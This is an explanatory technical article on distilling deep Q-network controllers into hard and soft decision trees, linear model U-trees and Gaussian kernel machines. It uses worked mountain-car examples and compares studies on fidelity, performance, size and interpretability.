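# Distilling deep Q-network controllers into decision trees and Gaussian kernel machines: fidelity, size and interpretability

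## What does it mean to distil a Q-network into a smaller controller?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that controls a system, such as a video-game character or a simulated car, by scoring every available action and taking the one with the highest score. Distilling the network means training a smaller model, called the surrogate, on its outputs until the surrogate chooses much the same actions. The surrogate may be a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests on the inputs, or a kernel machine, which compares the current situation with stored examples.

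*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) lists limited processing power, tight execution times and the need for verifiable safety guarantees as practical reasons for wanting a smaller controller. It also cites flight control and self-driving cars as fields where, at the time, opacity kept neural networks out of mass deployment. Even a small network is opaque. The one trained in the paper to drive a toy car up a hill has 1,419 adjustable numbers, called parameters. Anyone can print them out, but each layer mixes the results of the layer before it, so it is hard to say what a unit in the middle contributes.

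### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each time step the program receives a state, a set of numbers describing the situation, and outputs an action. The environment then produces a reward (a single number) and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a controller is a policy in use. A controller's return is its total reward in one episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Its performance is its average return over many episodes.

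One example is the mountain-car task, a benchmark since the 1990s, in which a car in a valley has to reach a hilltop. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so a good policy first backs the car up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity, and the controller can push left, push right or do nothing. The reward is −1 for each time step before the car reaches the hilltop, so a run of 150 steps has a return of about −150. The episode ends when the car reaches the hilltop or after 200 steps.

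Two further quantities measure expected future return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives their standard definitions. The value of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Training usually applies a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. Dahlin and colleagues used 0.99 for the mountain car, so a point lost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point lost now.

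Suppose, with invented figures, that the car is rolling backwards up the left slope. Pushing left would bring it to the goal after 90 more penalised steps, doing nothing after 91 and pushing right after 92. With a discount factor of 0.99 the Q-values are these:

| Action | Steps still to pay for | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | 90 | −59.5 |
| Do nothing | 91 | −59.9 |
| Push right | 92 | −60.3 |

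The highest is −59.5, so the controller pushes left. The three numbers are close together because a single push changes little. The choice depends only on their order, so adding ten to all of them would not change the car's behaviour.

### How the network learns its scores

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind introduced the DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained networks to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Most earlier successes on such inputs had relied on hand-designed features. Their network took in the last four frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and had one output for each possible action, so a single pass gave all the Q-values.

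Nobody knows the true Q-values in advance, so training has to make its own targets. It builds them from the network's estimate one step later. When action a in state s has produced a reward r and a next state s′, the target is

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′)

where γ is the discount factor. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between this target and the network's present output for a in s. In the mountain-car example, pushing left costs one point and leads to a state whose best Q-value is −59.1. The target is therefore −1 + 0.99 × (−59.1), which is −59.5. If the network had put out −57 for that action, the update would move its output down a little. Early estimates are mostly wrong, and they improve as information about how episodes end works its way back to earlier states.

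On its own, this loop can become unstable because consecutive moments of play are similar and every change to the network also changes its targets. Mnih and colleagues stored the latest million frames of play in a replay memory and trained on random samples from it. The formula behind their method also computes the targets with an earlier, fixed set of weights. To make the program try enough different actions, they had it act entirely at random at first, then gradually reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

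The networks beat all previous methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls learning a policy directly from pixels a major achievement. It adds that the same design worked for every game, although a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### From model compression to policy distillation

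Training a small model on a large one's answers predates the DQN. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the technique in 2006 as model compression. As Ba and Caruana recount in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, it involves passing unlabelled data through a large, accurate model and training a small model on the resulting scores. The large model is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student. In the 2006 work, the teachers were ensembles, groups of models that pool their predictions, and students with a thousandth of the parameters were often just as accurate. The student never sees the original labels, so a perfect copy would repeat the teacher's mistakes.

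Ba and Caruana's experiments give a reason to train a small model from a teacher. On a speech-recognition benchmark, a shallow network of about 12 million parameters trained on the original labels had an error rate of 23.1%. A shallow network of about the same size reached 21.6% when it learned from an ensemble of nine deep networks, slightly better than a deep network of equal size trained the ordinary way. A small model could evidently represent the better solution, but the available training methods could not find it from the raw data. Ba and Caruana concluded that the complexity of a learned model differs from the size of the representation best suited to learning it, and much of the hope for small surrogates of a DQN depends on that difference.

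Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name and examined what passes from teacher to student. An image classifier that recognises a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to wrong answers, and it rates "garbage truck" far above "carrot". These probabilities, called soft labels, contain information about which things resemble each other that the single label "BMW" lacks. To make the tiny probabilities large enough to learn from, Hinton and colleagues divided the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities, which are more even when the temperature is high. On handwritten digits, soft labels reduced a small network's test errors from 146 to 74, compared with 67 for the teacher. Even when they left every example of the digit 3 out of the student's training data, the student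 recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number in it.

A DQN does not fit this recipe directly, because its outputs are expected rewards and not probabilities. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, tried three ways around the problem on Atari games. The student could copy the Q-values themselves. It could learn only which action scored highest. Or it could learn probabilities computed from the Q-values at a very low temperature, 0.01, which sharpens differences where Hinton's high temperature blurs them. In the mountain-car example, a temperature of 1 would turn the three Q-values into probabilities of about 47%, 32% and 21%. At 0.01 practically all the probability falls on pushing left, and only near-exact ties stay soft. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, and their scores, as percentages of the teacher's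 score, were as follows:

| Game | Copying Q-values | Best action only | Sharpened probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

Copying the Q-values did worst, even though the students fitted them successfully. The choice of action often depends on a very small gap between two Q-values, and a squared error gives small gaps little weight. Training the student only on the best action avoids this problem, but it treats a near-tie as a clear-cut decision, which may amplify noise in an imperfect teacher. Four games are too few to rank the methods confidently, but the weakness of copying raw Q-values follows from how a DQN chooses actions, and the Breakout result is hard to explain otherwise.

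Rusu and colleagues then tested smaller students, this time on ten games. Students a quarter of the teacher's size outperformed it, those with a fifteenth of its parameters matched it, and the smallest, at 4% of its size, still reached 84% of its score on average. The researchers' explanation is that a network trained by Q-learning needs room for all the policies it goes through before it settles, while a student only has to learn the last one.

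All of this is offline distillation, in which the teacher has finished learning and a fixed set of its decisions serves as training data. In online distillation, teacher and student learn at the same time. Offline distillation is still used because of hardware constraints. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), for example, compresses a trained DQN to fit the equipment of a mobile network. Dahlin and colleagues use the simplest form of offline distillation, behavioural cloning. They record states that the DQN visits, label each with the action it chose, and train the surrogate on these pairs.

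The smallest student network that Rusu and colleagues made has 62,000 parameters, but it is no easier to read than its teacher. Researchers later made students more readable by using a different type of model. In 2017 Frosst and Hinton distilled an image classifier into a tree, and others soon did the same with policies. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and counted 34 that build a readable surrogate of an opaque policy. Of these, 17 use decision trees. The rest use graphs, programs, rules or equations, and the review has no category for kernel machines.

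### Replacing the network or explaining it

People build surrogates for two different purposes, and a surrogate can be good for one and useless for the other.

The distilled tree may replace the network. It is then judged by how well it controls the system and how easily people can read it, and disagreement with the network is not a fault in itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) aims to replace a network that balances a pole on a cart with a tree, without losing control quality. The network applied finely graded forces, while the tree switches rapidly between a few force levels. An engineer might worry that this would wear the motor, but the tree keeps the pole balanced.

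The surrogate may instead be used to explain the network, which stays in control while people study the tree to learn why the network acts as it does. The flipping would then be a serious defect, because it would give readers a false picture of how the network balances the pole. Fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the network's behaviour, now matters as well. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) measures it like ordinary accuracy, but compares the surrogate's outputs with the black box's outputs instead of the correct answers, so a faithful surrogate also reproduces the network's mistakes.

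In practice, a student can match its teacher's score without matching its actions, or the reverse. The student that scored 155% of its teacher's points on Q*bert would be a good replacement, but it plainly did not play the way its teacher did. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports examples of both. In RoadRunner, a decision tree distilled from a DQN chose the same action as the network only 54.7% of the time and still scored slightly higher. In MsPacman, a simple statistical model agreed with its teacher, a network trained by another method, in 82.9% of cases but played badly. *ReShap* (2026) therefore reports agreement and return separately for each game and training method.

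High fidelity does not remove every doubt about an explanation. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, grant that surrogates can reach reasonable performance and fidelity, but note that "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further, arguing that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that designers should use models people can understand from the start. That objection is strong against a surrogate that only explains the network, but much weaker against one that replaces it, because people can then inspect the model that chooses the actions.

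Rudin's advice raises the question of why anyone should train a network first. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes two routes, building a readable model into the learning program or distilling a surrogate afterwards, and takes the second. One possible reason to train a network first, suggested by Ba and Caruana's speech experiment, is that a small model may learn more from a good teacher than from the raw task. Whether that holds for a given control task needs testing, and a fair test would include a small model trained without the network.

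### Performance, fidelity and size

Dahlin and colleagues at the University of Southern California set out to compare different kinds of surrogate by the same measures. In their first version, from October 2020, they covered only decision trees, on the mountain car and a pole-balancing task, and listed kernel machines as future work. In 2021 they added Gaussian kernel machines and a car-racing task. They presented the work as a poster that year at "Reinforcement Learning for Real Life", a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

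They measure performance as average return. For fidelity they have two measures. Policy accuracy is the share of tested states in which surrogate and network choose the same action:

policy accuracy = (states with the same action) ÷ (all states tested)

The mountain car test covers a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, so a surrogate that chooses the same action as the network in 9,000 of the 10,000 states has a policy accuracy of 90%. The other measure compares the returns that the two controllers collect from the same set of starting states. The error is the typical difference between those returns, divided by the largest absolute return. Two controllers that reach the hilltop by different routes in the same number of steps would look alike on this measure but not on policy accuracy.

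Dahlin and colleagues define size as the number of trainable parameters. They model their measures on a scheme that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995 for rules extracted from neural networks. That scheme evaluated accuracy, fidelity, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility, which it measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Dahlin and colleagues do not measure consistency, and they count parameters instead of rules. Parameters can be counted in every kind of model, including a kernel machine, which has no rules.

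## How does a decision tree learn to imitate a Q-network?

A decision tree learns from a table of examples, so the first step is to build one from the trained network's behavior. Dahlin and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of their network on the mountain-car task. Each row of the table pairs a state with the action the network chose there. The table omits the Q-values, so predicting the action from the state is an ordinary classification problem.

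The table was balanced before any trees were trained, so that each action labels a third of its 167,085 rows. The network needed about 154 steps per episode, which should give some 231,000 rows, so the balancing probably discarded more than a quarter of them. It was probably done to keep small trees from ignoring rare actions. If the network does nothing in only 2% of states, a tree that never chooses that action can still be right 98% of the time, and a small tree may well leave it out. In the balanced table, a tree that leaves out an action gets at least a third of the rows wrong, but the table no longer reflects how often the car is in each situation.

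Balancing cannot help when the teacher uses only one action. In *ReShap*, an MsPacman network trained with A2C chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so the tree distilled from it is a single leaf.

The table also contains only states that the network reached. Dahlin and colleagues left it to future work to add states that the student reaches.

### Growing a hard tree

A hard decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each inner node and names an action at each leaf. Dahlin and colleagues grew theirs with scikit-learn, a Python library whose trees follow a method called CART (classification and regression trees). CART starts with all the rows in one group and tries every useful threshold on every input. It keeps the threshold that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, then repeats the search inside each group. The library's default measure of how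 mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

Gini impurity = 1 − Σp²

where p is the share of each action in the group and the sum runs over the actions. The impurity is 0 when all rows have the same action and about 0.67 when three actions are equally common.

Take ten invented mountain-car states, sorted by velocity:

| Position | Velocity | Network's action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −0.040 | Push left |
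| −0.60 | −0.030 | Push left |
| −0.80 | −0.020 | Push left |
| −0.20 | −0.010 | Push left |
| −0.90 | −0.005 | Do nothing |
| −0.70 | 0.005 | Push right |
| −0.85 | 0.010 | Do nothing |
| −0.50 | 0.020 | Push right |
| −0.30 | 0.030 | Push right |
| −0.10 | 0.040 | Push right |

Four rows push left, two do nothing and four push right, so the starting impurity is 1 − (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.64. There are nine places to cut the list by velocity and nine to cut it by position. Cutting at a velocity of −0.0075, halfway between the fourth and fifth rows, separates the four left pushes into a group with impurity 0. The other six rows have an impurity of 1 − ((2/6)² + (4/6)²) = 0.44. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.27. A cut at velocity 0 leaves one "do nothing" row on each side and scores 0.32, and the best cut by position scores 0.40. CART chooses the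 cut at velocity −0.0075 because it has the lowest weighted impurity.

In the group of six, a cut at position −0.775 separates the two "do nothing" rows from the four "push right" rows, which completes the tree. The tree pushes left if the velocity is at most −0.0075. Otherwise, it does nothing if the position is at most −0.775 and pushes right if the position is greater.

With real data the groups rarely become uniform so quickly, and the user usually sets a limit on depth, the largest number of tests between the root (the top of the tree) and a leaf. Dahlin and colleagues grew trees of depths 2 to 9, which allow at most 4 leaves at depth 2 and 512 at depth 9. CART is greedy, meaning that it makes the best cut available at each step and never revises it. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises earlier tree-learning methods in reinforcement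 learning for being greedy, because a poor early cut is hard to recover from.

### How a soft tree decides

In a soft decision tree, every inner node weighs all the inputs and sends the state left or right with a probability. Dahlin and colleagues took their design from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. The probability of taking the right-hand branch at a node is

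p = σ(β(x·w + b))

Here x is the state and w is the node's list of weights, which Frosst and Hinton call a filter. The product x·w is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant called the bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The factor β controls how sharp the decision is.

In an invented example, a tree of depth 2 with β = 1 takes as input a car's position, −0.5, and velocity, 0.02. The root has a weight of 1 for position and 60 for velocity, and a bias of 0.5. Its sum is −0.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the right branch gets 77% of the probability and the left branch 23%. With β = 5, the right branch would get 99.8%. The root's left child has weights of 2 and 50 and a bias of 0.4, which gives a sum of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60 for its right branch. The root's right child has weights of −1 and 40 and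 a bias of −0.5, which gives a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69 for its right branch.

Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the chance of arriving at each leaf. Every leaf holds a fixed set of action probabilities:

| Leaf | Branches taken | Path probability | Push left | Do nothing | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | 0.23 × 0.40 = 0.09 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
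| B | left, right | 0.23 × 0.60 = 0.14 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | right, left | 0.77 × 0.31 = 0.24 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| D | right, right | 0.77 × 0.69 = 0.53 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The leaf has one learned number for each action. A formula called the softmax turns these numbers into percentages by raising e to each one and dividing each result by the total. For example, leaf D's numbers might be 0, 1.10 and 2.77. Raising e to them gives about 1, 3 and 16, and dividing by their total, 20, gives 5%, 15% and 80%.

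We can get an action from this table by taking the most probable leaf, D, which pushes right, or by averaging all the leaves, weighted by path probability. The average gives 22% for pushing left, 29% for doing nothing and 49% for pushing right, so both methods choose the same action here. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate on their test data, but used the most probable leaf because the explanation is then just the list of filters on one path, rather than every filter in the tree.

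Even the single path can mislead slightly, because the most probable leaf may lie on the side that the root makes less likely. Suppose the root sends 55% of the probability right, its right child splits evenly, and its left child sends 99% one way. One leaf on the left then gets about 45%, while no leaf on the right gets more than 28%.

### Training a soft tree

CART adds one cut at a time, but a soft tree has a fixed size from the start, and gradient descent adjusts all its numbers together, as in a neural network. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

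loss = log(Σ P(leaf) × H(leaf)), with H(leaf) = −Σ T(a) × log L(a)

P(leaf) is the path probability, T(a) the probability that the teacher gives to action a, and L(a) the leaf's probability for that action. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when a leaf gives little probability to what the teacher did. (Frosst and Hinton print the minus sign in front of the outer logarithm, which would then have to take the log of a negative number. The version here has it inside.)

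If the network pushed right in the example, H is 0.22 for leaf D, which gives pushing right a high probability, and 3.00 for leaf A, which gives it a very low one. The weighted sum over the four leaves is 1.10. Training can lower this sum by routing such states to D with higher probability or by raising the probability of pushing right in the other leaves.

Without a correction, this procedure tends to get stuck with some nodes sending nearly all inputs to one branch, where σ is so flat that the weights barely change. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. They halved the penalty with each level of depth because an uneven split may be correct near the leaves.

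On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels. Training on a mixture of those labels and a neural network's probabilities raised accuracy to 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. The gain was smaller on a set of Connect 4 positions, from 78.63% to 80.60%. Dahlin and colleagues trained their soft trees on the DQN's chosen actions, so T(a) is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and the trees were trained without the extra information in soft labels.

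### Staircases and slanted cuts

Hard and soft trees divide the states into differently shaped regions. Each test in a hard tree uses a single input, so on a chart of position against velocity every cut is vertical or horizontal. The boundary where a soft node switches from favouring its left branch to favouring its right is a straight line that can lie at any angle. With more than two inputs, this boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane.

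Suppose the network's actions change along the diagonal of a square region. A hard tree can only approximate this boundary with a staircase. With 25 columns and one horizontal cut in each, the tree uses 49 inner nodes and misclassifies 1% of the square. Halving the error takes twice as many columns. One soft node can follow the diagonal exactly with two weights and a bias. When the boundary is parallel to an axis, as it would be if the network always pushed the car in the direction it was moving, one hard test is enough and the soft tree loses this advantage.

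Dahlin and colleagues plotted the policies of trees of depth 2, 5 and 8 beside the network's. Deeper soft trees approximated the network's policy with more straight cuts, and deeper hard trees with finer steps. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compares the same kinds of tree on a problem with two inputs. The standard CART tree was the least accurate, which the paper attributes to each cut using only one input. But a hard tree of the same depth with slanted cuts was only slightly better, while a soft tree did far better than both. Slanted cuts alone therefore cannot explain the soft tree's lead on this problem, some of which may come from training all the nodes together. The soft tree also had over 400 parameters, and the paper rates its interpretability as little to none.

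### Reading the filters of a soft tree

Frosst and Hinton had hoped for the opposite, and their image examples are persuasive. In a tree trained on digits, one node near the bottom separates only 3s from 8s. Its filter, displayed as a picture, highlights the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. In the Connect 4 tree, the root's filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and someone could learn a fact about the game from that.

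Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*. They trained soft trees of fixed depth to imitate a deep network that plays a version of Super Mario, then inspected the filters from the root downwards to see which parts of the scene led to which action probabilities. They called the result preliminary steps towards interpreting the policy. Dahlin and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own experiments and cite it as a case where the distilled models performed worse than the network. Filters that look meaningful are weaker evidence about a network when the tree containing them plays worse than the network does.

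In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, the Mario group (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2020) soon added another limitation, that a filter highlights which features matter but doesn't give the values they must take, as a rule does. For example, a filter might show that the square in front of Mario counts heavily, while a rule can add that Mario goes right when that square holds a red coin.

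For states that are not images, even judging which feature matters takes care. Dahlin and colleagues displayed the weights of a depth-3 mountain-car tree as coloured squares and concluded that the root depends most on velocity. But the car's position ranges over 1.8 units and its velocity over 0.14. Unless the inputs are rescaled, the velocity weight must be about 13 times the position weight to have the same influence over the full range.

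Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* that a soft tree is hard to read because its nodes mix features and its decisions are gradual. They remove both obstacles by converting the trained tree into a hard one, in which each node keeps only the input with the largest weight and each leaf keeps only its top action. In the worked example, the root would become the test "velocity above −0.0083". For a car at position −1.2 with velocity 0.005, the soft root favours the left branch, with a sum of −0.4, but the hardened root sends the car right. Such changes add up, and a hardened tree can perform much worse than the soft one it came from, according to *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. A compromise is to allow slanted cuts but keep them hard. *Interpretable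 and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits such trees to DQNs and other networks, then converts the trees into short programs that people can edit to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing features in a split makes a tree harder to read. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, argue that a tree with slanted cuts can be easier to read, because it needs fewer nodes and parameters than a tree that approximates the same boundary with a staircase of single-feature cuts. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing hard and soft trees for the pole-balancing task. Its larger hard tree has 59 nodes, but the main logic is in the top few, which test the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the soft trees, every split combines several features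 and an input partly follows several paths. The comparison rests on inspecting a few trees, but it fits the arithmetic above, since a person can check a threshold at a glance but has to calculate a weighted sum. Depth makes soft trees even harder to read, as Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) also note in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*.

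Ding and colleagues raise a more serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the network. When they repeated the imitation of the same policy, they got trees with markedly different structures and feature rankings. A filter from one tree may therefore reflect the training run more than the network.

### Copying Q-values instead of actions

The surrogates described so far learn which action the network, or another teacher, would choose. A tree can also learn the Q-values and then choose the action with the highest one, as the network does. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) presents a surrogate of this kind, with a separate tree for each action. Each inner node applies a hard test to a single input, and each leaf estimates the action's Q-value with a linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs. Training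 first adjusts the formulas in the leaves. When adjusting a leaf's formula stops helping, training splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variance among the Q-values on either side.

The resulting tree shows a Q-value for each action, whereas a hard tree trained on actions would show only which action to take. One rule that Liu and colleagues extracted covers a car moving very slowly towards the left-hand hill, where pushing right has the highest Q-value, −29.4. Another covers a car moving left faster and nearer the top, where pushing left is best at −25.2. A reader can see how promising each situation is and, by comparing the three Q-values, how much the choice of action matters.

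A tree that predicts Q-values accurately can still choose bad actions. Liu and colleagues trained several kinds of tree on the states and Q-values recorded while a Q-network learned the mountain-car task. M5 is another method for growing trees, and its leaves contain either constants or linear formulas.

| Surrogate | Average error in Q-value | Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | 240 | −178.7 |
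| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | 780 | −200.0 |
| CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.467 | 621 | −154.6 |

The network's return was −126.4. The U-tree had the largest errors in the table but played best of the trees, while the M5 tree with constant leaves had much smaller errors and never reached the hilltop within 200 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which included the network's clumsy early play. CART and M5 fitted that play as closely as the rest, while the U-tree adapted more to the later, better play. When they trained the U-tree on games played with the finished network instead, its return rose to −149.9.

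These trees have an average error of about 0.4, as large as the gap between neighbouring Q-values in the earlier mountain-car example. Each action has its own tree, and the errors may differ between trees, so errors of this size can easily change which action has the highest predicted Q-value. On the pole-balancing task, however, the U-tree had both the smallest average error and the best return of the distilled trees.

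Liu and colleagues also grew an older type of U-tree, with constant leaves, directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to copy. It never reached the hilltop either, and on the pole task it scored 20.9, compared with 145.8 for the distilled U-tree. This supports training a network first, though the two trees differ in design as well as in training.

Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, later retested the method on three control tasks. The original design starts each new leaf with its parent's formula. They found that this performed very badly, so they started the formula from small random numbers instead. Pruning superfluous leaves after training brought the Q-values closer to the network's on some tasks but had little consistent effect on play. The U-trees usually played better when they copied a network that coped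 well with noisy inputs, even if another network had reached the same target score. A policy that tolerates noisy inputs probably also tolerates some of the errors that copying introduces.

Liu and colleagues did not train any tree in their comparison on actions alone, so their results don't show whether actions or Q-values are the better target for trees. In Rusu and colleagues' Atari experiments, training on actions worked better than training on raw Q-values, but the students were neural networks. If the surrogate has to act, copying actions is the more direct choice, because training then concentrates on where the chosen action changes.

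Training on a single action label per state causes problems when two actions are equally good. *When RL and Control meet*, a set of slides by Nowé, a co-author of both Mario papers, gives the example of a 20-by-20 grid where a program has to walk to the top right corner and avoid some mud in the middle. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. If each square gets one of the two labels at random, a rule-learning program produces a patchwork of rules to reproduce these arbitrary choices. When the program may use either label, two rules are enough: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules ignore the mud, and a refinement step that checks how well they perform expands them to seven. A tree trained on single labels has the same problem, and may use many of its nodes to separate actions that the network rated almost equally.

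## How does a Gaussian kernel machine choose an action?

A Gaussian kernel machine keeps some of the training states, along with the actions the network chose there, and compares each new state with them. With two actions, coded as +1 and −1, its decision is

action = sign(Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b)

Here x is the new state, xᵢ a stored state, yᵢ the action stored with it, αᵢ its weight (a positive number) and b a constant. The kernel k measures how similar two states are. The Gaussian kernel is

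k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

where ‖xᵢ − x‖² is the squared distance, found by squaring the difference in each input and adding up the results. Similarity is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The larger γ is, the faster it falls.

The units of the inputs matter because the distance combines differences in all of them. Two mountain cars at the same position, one moving left at full speed and the other moving right at full speed, differ in velocity by only 0.14. With γ = 1 and no rescaling, their similarity is 0.98, although they probably need opposite actions. Users therefore usually rescale the inputs first.

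### A decision worked by hand

Suppose a machine learns to push left (−1) or right (+1) from three training states. Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average, and γ is 0.5. Training gives the weights in the table and b = 0.308. The new state is (−1, 0), which means the car is one standard deviation to the left of its average position and has average velocity.

| Stored state | Position, velocity | Weight | Squared distance | Similarity | Contribution |
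|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (push right) | −1, 1 | 0.7125 | 1 | 0.607 | +0.432 |
| R2 (push right) | 1, 1 | 0.7125 | 5 | 0.082 | +0.058 |
| L1 (push left) | 0, −1 | 1.425 | 2 | 0.368 | −0.524 |

The contributions add up to −0.034. Adding b gives 0.274, which is positive, so the machine pushes right.

The machine pushes right because of the constant b, which doesn't belong to any stored case. The new state resembles R1 most, but L1 has twice the weight, and the three stored states together slightly favour pushing left.

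### Margins, support vectors and the penalty C

The weights come from a method that *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced for data that no boundary separates perfectly. The method treats each state as a point in a space with very many dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate the two actions. Training picks the separating boundary with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training states. Only the states at the edge of this gap, called support vectors, affect where the boundary lies. All other states get a weight of zero, and the machine can discard them. The kernel computes the necessary inner products directly from the original inputs, so the coordinates in the larger space are never needed.

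The scores are scaled so that states at the edge of the margin get exactly +1 or −1, as all three stored states do in the example. When the actions overlap, some training states have to fall short of these scores, and the penalty C sets the price of each shortfall. Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, give the problem in the form that software usually solves:

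minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

In this form, C is the largest value any weight can take. The last condition requires the weights for each of the two actions to add up to the same total, as in the example, where 0.7125 + 0.7125 = 1.425.

L1 needs a weight of 1.425, so the solution above requires a C at least that large. With C = 1, L1 gets a weight of 1 and the other two get 0.5 each. The score at L1 weakens from −1 to −0.40, but the machine still pushes left there. With C = 0.1, b rises to 0.95 and the stored states can no longer outweigh it, so the machine pushes right everywhere. Keerthi and Lin show that as C approaches zero with γ fixed, a Gaussian kernel machine assigns every state to the action that is more common in the training data.

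### More than two actions

A support vector machine separates two classes, so a controller with more than two actions needs several. Dahlin and colleagues used scikit-learn's *SVC*, which trains one machine for every pair of actions, or n(n−1)/2 machines for n actions. Each machine picks one of its two actions, and the controller takes the action picked most often. The mountain car would need 3 machines, and a car-racing task with 12 actions needs up to 66.

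Training time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, and according to the documentation, training may be impractical beyond tens of thousands of examples. The mountain-car table has 167,085 rows. This may be why Dahlin and colleagues tried kernel machines only on car racing, where their largest data set has 4,068 frames.

### Do the stored cases explain the action?

Dahlin and colleagues call kernel machines interpretable because the contribution of each support vector can explain a decision. To find out why the car braked, an engineer can look up the stored frames that contributed most to braking. This works only if a few frames account for most of the decision and if frames that are similar under the kernel also look similar to the engineer.

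A kernel machine's decision can be hard to explain because it may depend on so many frames. On a set of three tracks, even the sparsest of Dahlin and colleagues' kernel machines kept 28% of its training frames, more than a thousand. When γ is small, nearly all of these affect each decision. Suppose 500 frames favour braking, with an average similarity of 0.51 to the new frame, and 500 oppose it, with an average of 0.49. If all the weights are 1, braking wins by 255 to 245, and no short list of frames explains why. When γ is large, only near-copies of the new frame count, and the explanation is that the network braked in practically the same frame before. With 12 actions, a full explanation also has to cover the comparisons between braking and each of the 11 alternatives. Dahlin and colleagues do not report how many frames a typical decision depends on.

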